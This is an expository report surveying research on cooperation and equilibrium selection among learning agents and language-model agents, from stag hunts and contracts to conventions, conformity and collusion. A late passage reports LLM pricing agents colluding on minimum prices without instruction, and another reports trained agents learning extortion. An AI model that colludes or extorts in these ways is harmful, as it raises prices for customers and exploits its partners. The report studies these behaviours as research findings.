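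An inequity-averse agent subtracts g times the payoff gap from its reward when it is ahead and e times the gap when it is behind. In the running game, the payoffs differ only when one hunter chooses stag alone, and the gap is 3. The loss from unilaterally leaving (stag, stag) rises from 1 to 1 + 3g, and the loss from unilaterally leaving (hare, hare) rises from 3 to 3 + 3e. Stag becomes risk-dominant only if g exceeds e by more than 2/3, so an aversion to being ahead favours cooperation but an aversion to being behind works against it. Hughes and colleagues reported in 2018 that inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal dilemmas, such as harvesting games where taking more now leaves less for later.

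### How much must agents share?

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) measures how much reward agents must share to support cooperation in larger environments. Each agent keeps a fraction of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. In the stag hunt, this report's running example, hunting stag is risk-dominant if both hunters keep less than two-thirds of their own rewards.

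They first trained seven selfish agents and then increased reward sharing step by step, with five random seeds. In Commons Harvest, apples stop growing in any patch that the agents empty. The group's total reward was 295 when each agent kept 33% of its own reward and 540 when each kept 29%, and further sharing did not raise it. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, the total was highest when each agent kept 25%. Keeping 29% is equivalent to valuing each other agent's reward 0.4 times as much as one's own, and keeping 25% is equivalent to valuing it 0.5 times as much. In one Clean Up run, an agent cleaned full-time, picked no apples, and got all its reward from the other agents' sharing.

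In a third environment, sharing didn't help. Cooperation was already generally in each agent's own interest there, but agents trained without a gradual curriculum failed to discover this because the benefit came much later.

These thresholds apply only if all the agents take part. The sharing also has to continue, at least in Commons Harvest, where Willis and colleagues found that an agent earned more for itself by overharvesting no matter how many others held back.

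### A contract step by step

Under a contract, agents transfer reward only after particular actions. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposes a contract before the game starts, and any other agent can veto it.

1. The first hunter proposes that anyone who hunts hare while the other hunts stag must pay the other 3.5.
2. If the second hunter refuses, they play the original game.
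3. If it accepts, a lone stag hunter gets 3.5 instead of 0, and its partner gets −0.5 instead of 3. The other payoffs stay the same.
4. Stag is now better against stag (4 rather than −0.5) and against hare (3.5 rather than 3), so both hunt stag and nobody pays.

Suppose a binding contract makes a hunter who chooses hare pay x to one who chooses stag. The loss from deviating becomes 1 + x when both hunt stag and 3 − x when both hunt hare, just as with a bonus of x. Stag is again risk-dominant when x is above 1 and always the best choice when x is above 3, but no outsider has to fund the payment. Hunters who expect to end up at hare without the contract each gain 1 by signing if it moves them to stag. In the prisoner's dilemma, making a defector pay the other player more than 1 makes cooperation the best choice. Voluntary gifts after the game don't have this effect, because a selfish agent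 has no reason to give them.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if a single agent proposes the contract and a wide enough range of contracts is available, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total reward. (In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent can gain by deviating at any point, including after a refusal.) But the proposer can leave the others no better off than if they had refused. The guarantee can also fail if more than one agent may propose.

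In the prisoner's dilemma with two, four and eight agents, contracts led to full cooperation, while agents trained separately or allowed to give gifts ended up defecting. In harder games, agents could settle on poor contracts before learning how to respond to good ones. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore trained them first under random contracts, then let them learn which ones to propose and accept. In the three harder games, this method did at least as well as a central controller in nearly every case. The researchers designed the contracts by hand, for example as a payment for each piece of waste cleaned, so someone has to know which behaviour to reward.

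### Mediators

A mediator acts on behalf of the agents that opt in. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prefer using a mediator to changing the agents' rewards, partly because a developer can set the rewards of a self-driving car but not those of the people who use it.

In the stag hunt example, a mediator could act for the hunters who opt in, choosing stag if both do and hare if only one does. A hunter that opts in gets 4 if the other also does and 3 otherwise. This is never less than it would get by hunting hare, so it needs hardly any confidence that its partner will opt in.

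Ivanov and colleagues trained the mediator and the agents together. In a prisoner's dilemma, the agents opted in about 96% of the time. The mediator cooperated 98% of the time when both had opted in and about 1% of the time when only one had.

Larger groups have a free-rider problem. Suppose three agents can each contribute 1 to a fund that doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all three. If the mediator always contributes on its members' behalf, even when only two agents have joined, the third gains 4/3 by staying out and only 1 by joining. The mediator can remove this advantage by contributing only 75% of the time when just two have joined, so that staying out also gains 1 on average. Ivanov and colleagues trained one mediator to maximise its members' total reward and another under an added constraint that discourages free-riding. The table gives the agents' average reward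 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Agents | No mediator | Mediator without the constraint | Mediator with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

Longer commitments also helped. In a repeated version with three agents, the constrained mediator achieved 0.48 when agents could opt out every round and 0.99 when each decision lasted ten rounds.

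### Do agents sign, and who enforces the agreement?

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested mediators and contracts on language models that were told to maximise their own points but were not trained in the games. They used five models from 2024 and 2025, one of them both with and without reasoning, in four social dilemmas. The models achieved 7% of the possible gain from full cooperation without mediators or contracts, 70% with mediators and 80% with contracts. With either one, they achieved nearly 100% when the researchers simulated users switching to the models that scored best.

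These agents wrote the contracts and mediator plans themselves and voted on which to use. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can then be an equilibrium, but that rejecting every contract and defecting can be one too. The agents therefore face a new selection problem over whether to sign. Contracts also divided the gains unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged more than it would have earned under full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got little more than half of the possible gain. In a stag hunt, contracts were the only device that didn't solve the problem for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, possibly because contracts are harder to reason about.

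In all these experiments, the software enforced the agreements. Agents could not keep a payment they owed or take back control from the mediator partway through a commitment. Outside training, somebody has to observe what the agents do and be able to collect payments or control their actions. The enforcer also has to decide which agreements to allow, since two sellers could sign a contract that fines whoever undercuts the other. If enforcement later stops, cooperation can last in a stag hunt but not in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, just as when a bonus ends.

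## Do communication, training partners and group growth change the outcome?

A developer can change what agents expect of each other, or which agents play together, without changing the payoffs. In a stag hunt, this could be enough to move agents to (stag, stag), because that outcome is already an equilibrium.

### Does a promise to hunt stag carry information?

Economists call costless, non-binding messages "cheap talk". Robert Aumann concluded in 1990, in the argument that persuaded Harsanyi, that cheap talk should have no effect in some stag hunts.

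The running game is not one of these stag hunts, because a hare hunter earns 3 whatever the other hunter does and so has no reason to mislead anyone. Suppose instead that a hare hunter earns 3.5 when the other hunts stag, because fewer people are then chasing hares. If the other hunts stag, a hunter who plans to hunt hare now gains 0.5, and one who plans to hunt stag gains 4. Both kinds of hunter therefore want the other to hunt stag, and both will promise to hunt stag themselves. If all hunters make this promise but only 60% plan to keep it, a hunter who hears it should still be only 60% sure that the other will hunt stag, and stag is worth hunting only above 86%.

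*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) describes Joseph Farrell's reply that Aumann's argument is convincing if the sender chooses an action before sending a message. If the message comes first, a sender who promises to hunt stag and expects to be believed does best by keeping the promise. Both views are consistent, and which one is right depends on what the players believe about each other.

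### Experiments with messages

Charness reports results from the 1992 stag hunt experiment by Cooper and colleagues. In the last 11 of 22 rounds, both players chose stag 0% of the time without messages, 53% with a message from one player and 90% with messages from both. Hare paid the same whatever the other player did, so players who chose hare had no reason to mislead the other player, and the game does not test Aumann's argument.

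Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested it with messages from both players. Hare paid 900 against stag and 700 against hare, while two stag hunters got 1,000 each. According to Charness, players announced stag 81% of the time but chose it only 42% of the time, compared with 19% without messages. After both had announced stag, 50% of choices were stag, compared with 96% when Clark and colleagues repeated the game by Cooper and colleagues. Promises therefore seem less reliable when a hare hunter benefits from making them, although stag was also slightly riskier in the game where this was true.

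Charness's own results were much more favourable to cheap talk. Students in Barcelona played ten rounds with changing partners, and one player in each pair could send a written message. Hare again paid more when the other player chose stag than when they chose hare.

| Game and order of moves | Senders who announced stag (or cooperation) | Pairs in which both chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no messages | – | 16% |
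| Stag hunt, message before action | 95% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, action before message | 82% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before action | 79% | 2% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, only 7 of the 71 senders who announced cooperation actually cooperated, so the students did not simply feel bound by what they had written. The order of moves mattered as Farrell had suggested. When senders acted first, two of the six groups hunted stag almost all the time, two soon settled on hare and two were still mixed after ten rounds. Schlag and Vida (2015) explain the importance of order with a model in which players believe messages whenever they can.

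Devetag and Ortmann count Charness's results as support for Aumann, but the results support him only when the sender acts before sending the message. When Charness used Clark and colleagues' payoffs with one-way messages, 84% of pairs reached stag, so the payoffs alone cannot explain why the two experiments disagree. Two-way messages may be harder to interpret, or people may trust handwritten messages more than computer messages.

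Messages are less reliable in groups. Devetag and Ortmann report that Blume and Ortmann raised efforts in a minimum-effort game by letting all members announce their intentions. Dong, Montero and Possajennikov (2015), in *Communication, Leadership and Coordination Failure*, tested two weaker devices, using payoffs that Brandts and Cooper had chosen to make coordination fail. In one, a leader suggested an effort level, and in the other, the leader chose an effort first and the rest saw it. Neither device helped groups that had already settled on low effort to recover, and only 30% to 40% of new groups avoided falling to the lowest level. A sizeable minority of followers chose the lowest effort whatever the leader did, and one such member is enough to make high effort pointless for everyone else.

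### Agents that learn to signal

Learning agents start without a shared language, so a message has no meaning until they give it one. A message channel therefore adds new equilibria. In a "babbling" equilibrium, messages carry no information, so nobody gains by listening. Garrido-Merchán matches this to the case where reinforcement learners ignore a communication channel.

Skyrms's *Signals, Evolution and the Explanatory Power of Transient Information* studies costless signals in evolving populations that play the stag hunt. Such signals could help stag hunting spread. Suppose everyone hunts hare and sends message 0, until a few newcomers send message 1 and hunt stag only with others who send it. The newcomers earn 4 with each other and 3 with everyone else, while the rest always earn 3, so the newcomers' behaviour spreads. Without messages, hunting stag earns more than hunting hare only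 if more than 75% of the whole population hunts stag, but with messages that threshold applies only among those who send message 1, however few they are.

This works only if hare hunters rarely send message 1. When new agents send messages at random, as they usually do, most of those who send message 1 are hare hunters, and the others learn to ignore it. In the version where a hare hunter gains when the other agent hunts stag, hare hunters also have a reason to copy the message once it works. Results for well-mixed populations may not carry over to networks. Zollman's *Talking to Neighbors* finds very different results for a stag hunt with signals when agents interact locally.

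### Growing a group from two members

In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Weber (2006) tested whether a group that starts as a pair can keep a pair's usual success in minimum-effort games as it grows. Players chose efforts from 1 to 7, with the same incentives as in the original experiment by Van Huyck and colleagues. Two students played several rounds before others joined, almost always one at a time, until there were 12. Everyone knew the schedule in advance. Entrants had seen the lowest effort in every earlier round in nine sessions, but not in the other three. Five other groups had 12 members from the start.

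| Type of group | Lowest effort in the fourth round with 12 members |
|---|---|
| Started with 12 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 |
| Grew, entrants saw the history | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7 |
| Grew, entrants did not see the history | 1, 1, 1 |

Three of the nine groups whose entrants saw the history reached 12 members with everyone still choosing 7. Three others fell to 1 before reaching 12 members, but only after growing past nine. When entrants did not see the history, every group was at 1 by the time it had eight members. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were few groups and the differences between the types of group are marginally significant when each group counts as one observation.

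Growth helps because it divides one hard problem into several easier ones. Members of a new large group must be almost certain of every other member before choosing 7 is worthwhile. When one person joins a group whose members already trust each other, they need to be only 50% sure of the newcomer. The history matters because the newcomer must also trust them.

How fast a group grows also matters. In a related experiment, Weber let four managers decide when to add people. All four added people too fast, and the lowest effort fell. Two of them started again more slowly and built groups of 12 with lowest efforts of 6 and 7. In one session, members learned from the group's history to expect the lowest effort to fall by one whenever somebody joined, and some lowered their own effort in advance.

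A training curriculum could copy this by starting with two agents and adding more, but an untrained agent is a worse entrant than an informed student. If one newcomer picks its effort at random, the existing members' best response is to drop from 7 to 4. Their best response is 3 with two random newcomers and 1 with eleven. The developer could freeze the existing members at 7 until the newcomer learns that its best response is also 7. Starting the newcomer as a copy of an existing member would avoid the problem. Either method replaces the history that Weber's entrants saw, but Weber's results are for people and do not show how well these methods would work for learning algorithms.

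### Choosing partners

In *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011) let people in a minimum-effort game refuse to interact with each other. In each of 30 rounds, members of groups of 8 or 24 chose an effort from 1 to 7 and named the partners they wanted. Two people interacted only if both agreed. A player's earnings depended on the lowest effort among the player and their partners, and were multiplied by the share of the group they interacted with.

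With fixed partners, the average lowest effort was 2.9 in groups of 8 and 1 in groups of 24. When people could choose their partners, everyone chose an effort of 7 within ten rounds in nine of the ten groups of 8. In the three groups of 24, at least 98% of choices were 7 from the ninth round until the last, when some people lowered their effort.

The groups reached this outcome through exclusion. Suppose seven members of a group choose effort 7 and the eighth chooses 1. Each of the seven earns 10 points if they all interact, but a member who refuses to interact with the eighth earns 6/7 of 130, or about 111. In groups of 8, when someone had just made the lowest effort among a player's partners, and less than the player's own, the player refused them 39% of the time. Players refused people who had made at least as much effort as themselves only 0.6% of the time. More than 70% of the low-effort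 members who were refused then raised their effort, and most still wanted to interact with the person who had refused them. By the end, nearly everyone interacted with everyone else.

Stochastic stability predicts the opposite outcome. Riedl and colleagues prove that with exact best responses and rare mistakes, everyone ends up interacting and choosing the lowest effort, with or without partner choice. The players in their experiments looked further ahead than best responders do. About half of their refusals to interact reduced their own earnings in the short run, but could pay off later if the person they refused raised their effort. Learners that respond only to immediate reward would have no such reason to refuse. The published version, *Efficient coordination in weakest link games* (2016), reports that partner choice also leads to efficient coordination with different information and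 payoffs, and even when exclusion does not materially affect the excluded person.

### Committed minorities

Adding players who never adapt also changes the set of players. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people for ten online groups of 20 to 30. Random pairs tried to give the same name to a picture of a face, and each group soon agreed on a name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name.

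All five minorities below 25% failed. The largest was 21%, and on average only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. All five minorities between 25% and 31% succeeded, with at least 72% of the other members adopting the new name. In one case, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

A minority well below half can succeed because people judge by a few recent meetings. In Centola and colleagues' model, each person responds to roughly their last 12 meetings. If 25% of partners use the new name, about 1.4% of people will by chance have encountered it in most of those meetings. They switch, which makes the name more common for everyone else. At 15%, only 0.07% switch, and they tend to switch back.

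Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal threshold. The two names in their experiment were equally good, whereas in the running game the threshold depends on the direction of the change. If agents respond to the whole population, a group committed to hare needs just over 25% of the population to move the rest from stag to hare, but a group committed to stag needs more than 75% to move them back. Both thresholds are lower if agents respond to small samples. A developer can use agents with frozen policies as the committed group to promote cooperation, but someone else can use them to undermine it. Centola and colleagues mention governments that place covert participants in online communities.

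### Varied training partners

Agents trained only with each other often learn to defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, changed this by varying the partners. Their agents were small neural networks that could remember all 100 rounds of an episode. In half of the episodes they met another learning agent, and in the other half a simple fixed strategy, drawn at random, whose probability of cooperating depended on the result of the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of partner they had.

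The agents learned to cooperate with each other under two different training algorithms. They learned to defect when Weis and colleagues either removed the fixed strategies or gave the agents a label that identified the partner. The researchers then trained agents in stages to find out why.

1. An agent trained only against the fixed strategies learned to work out its partner's strategy during an episode and switch to the best response. This is in-context learning, since the agent's behaviour changes while its network stays the same.
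2. The researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means cooperating just enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the partner while keeping most of the gain.
3. Two extorting agents then trained against each other. Each one's pressure made the other cooperate more within an episode, and training reinforced the change.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the shaper that reciprocated only 40% of the time exploited a naive learner in the same way. An extorter can gain from influencing its partner only because the partner adapts, and it would gain nothing from a partner that always defected. Unlike in most opponent shaping, the partner here adapts within the episode, and the extorter needs no separate model of how the partner learns.

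An agent that sees its partner's label knows which fixed strategy it faces, so it can choose the best response at once and never has to learn how to adapt during an episode.

The same logic could help in a repeated stag hunt. If an agent can get an adaptable hare hunter to switch by hunting stag alone for four rounds, it gives up a total payoff of 12 from hares but then gains an extra 1 in each of the remaining 96 rounds. In a single round, the agent has no time to influence its partner, and training with varied partners who hunt stag half the time on average would teach it to hunt hare.

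The evidence so far comes from pairs of small networks in one game, and it is weaker for one of the two algorithms. When Weis and colleagues trained extorting agents against each other with a standard policy gradient method, some pairs cooperated at first but later returned to defection. The second stage also suggests a risk after deployment, because an agent that adapts to its partner but no longer trains can meet somebody else's agent that has learned to extort it.

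### What the developer must control

The changes differ in how much of the system a developer has to control and in how well cooperation survives when new agents arrive.

| Change | What the developer must control | When new agents join |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | A shared channel, and whether agents choose their actions before or after talking | They must give the messages the same meaning |
| Gradual growth | When each agent joins and what it knows beforehand | Cooperation can last if they join slowly and know the history |
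| Partner choice | Whether agents can refuse partners and see their past behaviour | Existing members can exclude them until they cooperate |
| Committed minority | Enough agents to pass the tipping point | A large enough group committed to something else can reverse the change |
| Varied partners | The agent's training and the range of partners in it | The agent can adapt to them, but they may exploit it |

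Of these experiments, only Weber's tested newcomers directly. Riedl and colleagues kept their groups fixed, so their results show that exclusion can discipline existing members. It is a reasonable guess that exclusion would also work on newcomers, but they didn't test this.

A developer who trains only one agent cannot decide who joins a group or how quickly, but can vary that agent's training partners and let it refuse to interact. If agents cannot refuse and the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's reward, one newcomer that never raises its effort can undo the whole group's cooperation.

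## Where do groups of language-model agents settle?

The learners in the earlier sections mostly started from simple beliefs or random behaviour and adjusted them over many rounds. A language-model agent starts with habits from its training on text. Its network usually stays fixed during play, and it adapts because the prompt before each choice includes a record of earlier rounds. The agents in a group are also often copies of one model.

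Much of the theory also applies to language-model agents. The record in the prompt resembles the sample of past rounds in Young's model, and the way a language model responds to each possible record is its learning rule. Groups of these agents have basins of attraction and tipping points. But habits can make an agent favour one of two actions with identical payoffs, and copies of the same model do not make mistakes independently, although most of the theorems assume that agents do. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) cautions that the theories are useful reference points but do not establish that language models form beliefs in the way the theories describe.

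### Conventions without a leader

In a naming game, two agents try to choose the same name, and every name is as good as any other. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this game in groups of 24 copies of one model. Agents were paired at random, and each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw only its own last five interactions, and its prompt did not mention a group. With each of the four models tested, the whole group settled on a single letter. Three of the models took about 15 rounds.

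Some letters won far more often than others, even though the payoffs favoured none. When there were only two letters, Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents had no significant preference at first. But after failing twice, an agent switched to M 85% of the time if its last partner had played M, and to Q only 45% of the time if its last partner had played Q. This difference favoured M as agents kept meeting each other, so testing a single agent before play would not have revealed the group's bias.

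The researchers then added committed agents, which always used the other letter, to groups that had already agreed on one. The share of committed agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter, compared with about 25% in Centola and colleagues' experiment with people. In the 2% case the group had 48 members, so one committed agent was enough. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned their weaker letter without any committed agents. Agents broke weak conventions more often than strong ones, and Bergin and Lipman showed that this kind of difference in mistake rates can select either equilibrium.

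Group size also affects which equilibrium agents settle into. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured how likely four models were to choose each of two words after each of the 1,365 possible records of up to five interactions. They used these probabilities to simulate much larger groups. Individual GPT-4o agents had no preference between "White" and "African", but groups settled on "African" in 60% of runs with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and practically all with 1,000. Groups can also reverse an individual preference. Llama agents choosing between "straight" and "gay" leaned towards "straight" on their own, but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay".

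As in the earlier models, large groups stay close to the average path, so they reach the same basin every time. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000. A developer who tests five agents therefore cannot assume that five hundred would settle into the same equilibrium.

### Following the majority

In *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (*Science Advances*, 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia instead showed agents, one at a time, what all the others had chosen and had them choose again. The options were meaningless letters, and the agents had no memory, reward or instruction to agree.

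Let m be the first option's share of the group minus the second's. For nearly all of the ten models, the probability of choosing the first option was close to

½ × (1 + tanh(βm)) = 1/(1 + exp(−2βm)),

where β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. This is the logit choice of the earlier sections. An agent with a sensitivity of 2β would behave in the same way in a game that pays 1 for matching and nothing otherwise.

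For most models, β falls as the group grows. If β is below 1, the group stays close to an even split. Full agreement requires a higher β, because each agent in a unanimous group still picks the other option with probability about exp(−2β). The expected number of dissenters among N agents is below one only if β is above ½ ln N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

The preprint *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) estimates the largest group of agents that can agree in a reasonable time. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. The limit rose roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026)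 attributes the limit to perception, since models recognise a 75% majority in a list of any length but have more trouble detecting a slight majority as the list grows.

These models are from 2023 and 2024, so size alone may rarely stop current models from agreeing. Agents' limited view of the group may be a bigger obstacle. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), agents on a network saw only their neighbours' choices. GPT-5.6 Sol and Mistral Large followed local majorities strongly, much as people do. But some Mistral groups got stuck in a divided state where most agents agreed with most of their neighbours, as did the people on Mäs and Helbing's ring.

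### When the group leans one way

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, asked groups of 50 agents to choose between meaningful opinions. The models usually favoured one of them, which adds a bias h to the formula:

½ × (1 + tanh(β(m + h))).

Logit hunters in the running game follow this equation exactly, with β equal to their sensitivity b and h equal to −1/2. A group can therefore hold an opinion against its own bias under the same condition that lets hunters stay at stag, which for a bias of this size is that β is above 3.59.

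With Google's Gemma 3 27B, groups that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always moved to self-identification. When about 90% of agents started with biological sex classification, the group stayed with it in virtually every run. The same could happen for more than 60% of the opinion pairs tested with Gemma and about 30% of those tested with ChatGPT. Adding agents temporarily can have the same effect. In one run, the researchers added 35 agents that always supported biological sex classification, and the original 50 stayed with that opinion after the 35 were removed. But when the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 added agents had only a temporary effect.

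Agents may conform less in ordinary work, where some answers are better than others. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that models that usually solved the tasks on their own conformed to the group 10% of the time, compared with 32% for people in Solomon Asch's experiments. Each model conformed most on the tasks that were hardest for it.

### Stag hunts and prisoner's dilemmas

In naming games all the equilibria are equally good. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on games where the payoffs differ, including 317 stag hunts and 490 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. Each game was a realistic story with payoffs between −10 and 10. In one, a defence minister and a rival each had to decide whether to limit autonomous weapons.

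In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) used neutral labels such as "Option J" instead. The main prisoner's dilemma had the payoffs used earlier for repeated games (5, 3, 1 and 0). The models played ten rounds and knew which was the last. The table's final column covers this game and similar repeated dilemmas.

| Model | Chose stag in stories | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma stories | Cooperated in repeated dilemmas with neutral labels |
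|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% | 98% | about 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 18% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 9% | 56% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 39% | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 64% | 49% | 1.5% |

On average, the 15 models chose stag 57% of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast had the lowest rate, at 20%. Payoffs alone cannot explain these choices. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini cooperated more in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt, although cooperation is an equilibrium only in the stag hunt. GPT-5 Nano cooperated in about half of the one-shot stories but almost never in the neutrally worded games, even though those games were repeated, which usually makes cooperation easier. The wording is a likely reason, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

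The models in the last column are not perfectly comparable because Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, while the other three also played against language models. But GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2% of the time after its partner had just cooperated, so uncooperative partners do not fully explain its low cooperation rate.

The models also differed in the last round, when a defector can no longer be punished. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time until the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth.

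In games with two equilibria, pairs of models often reach neither. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that pairs of ordinary models reached an equilibrium in 17% to 33% of these games. For GPT-OSS, a reasoning model, the figure was 44% to 56%, close to the 47% to 53% for people. Like people, it tended to reach the equilibrium that was better for both players.

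Payoffs still affect choices. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that models mostly adapted predictably when the payoffs changed. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) studies changes in the scale of the payoffs, which in theory don't affect which action is best.

### Copies that act alike

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) gives a rough indication of how similarly copies of the same model behave. When the same model answered each scenario five times, all five answers matched in 93% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 48% for Llama 3.3 70B. Agreement was lower in games with many possible actions, such as the minimum-effort game.

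Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. In a programming task, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their code branch the same name. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claude.

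Shared mistakes also undermine the usual argument for risk dominance. Ten hunters who err independently 1% of the time spend about 26 billion rounds in the hare equilibrium for every round in the stag equilibrium. If in 1% of rounds their mistakes are shared, so that either all ten err or none do, the ratio falls to about 2 to 1, because a single shared mistake moves the whole group from either equilibrium to the other.

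Similarity can also support cooperation if agents know about it. Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar their partner was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%, before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Without this information, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine went from always defecting when told 0% to always cooperating when told 100%, with most of the change between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level.

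The researchers model this by assuming that if an agent changes its action, its partner makes the same change with probability s. In the running example, an agent at (hare, hare) expects a payoff of 4s from switching to stag and 3 from staying with hare. If s is above 3/4, (hare, hare) is no longer stable, while (stag, stag) is stable at any s. It is controversial whether this reasoning is rational, because one agent's choice does not cause the other's. The reasoning can also be unfounded, since Gemini and Claude responded to the similarity score even when it was random noise.

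### Setting prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer's *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) studied pricing agents built on GPT-4. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and seemingly harmless phrases in their prompts changed how high the prices went. Concern about price wars partly explained the high prices.

In Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold the same product at the same wholesale cost, and each had to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". The agents had already learned this argument in training, whereas Q-learners have to discover by trial and error that high prices are profitable.

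When the agents had no direct channel to each other, they used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but the evidence is weaker because identical sellers in full competition would also charge the same price, just above cost. As with Q-learners, customers pay more when collusion succeeds.

### Does trained cooperation survive new partners?

Even if no agent's network changes during play, the mix of agents can change as users switch to models that do well. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) simulated this with a game in which a group risks a loss unless its members' contributions reach a target. When the population was a single group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least and so earned more than its partners. Groups then reached the target less often than groups of randomly chosen models. In larger populations, selection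 favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite when the risk was moderate or high, and groups of only that model achieved the best possible total.

Developers can also train models to cooperate. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* found that ordinary reinforcement learning made fairly cooperative language models opportunistic. Training with Advantage Alignment, the shaping method described earlier, raised the group's rewards and left the models hard for greedy partners to exploit. This is encouraging for encounters with unfamiliar partners, but establishing cooperation with a stranger is harder than resisting exploitation.

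Affonso's data on models from different companies show how hard it is to resist exploitation and still sustain cooperation. Models that usually cooperated did so less when their partner tended to defect. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. This protects it from exploitation. But if two agents with exactly these rates both began by cooperating, each would cooperate only about 44% of the time by round 20, because a defection by one usually leads the other to defect in the next round. If they cooperated 30% of the time after a defection instead of 4.5%, they would keep cooperating in about 81% of rounds, but a partner that always defected could exploit them in 30% of rounds.
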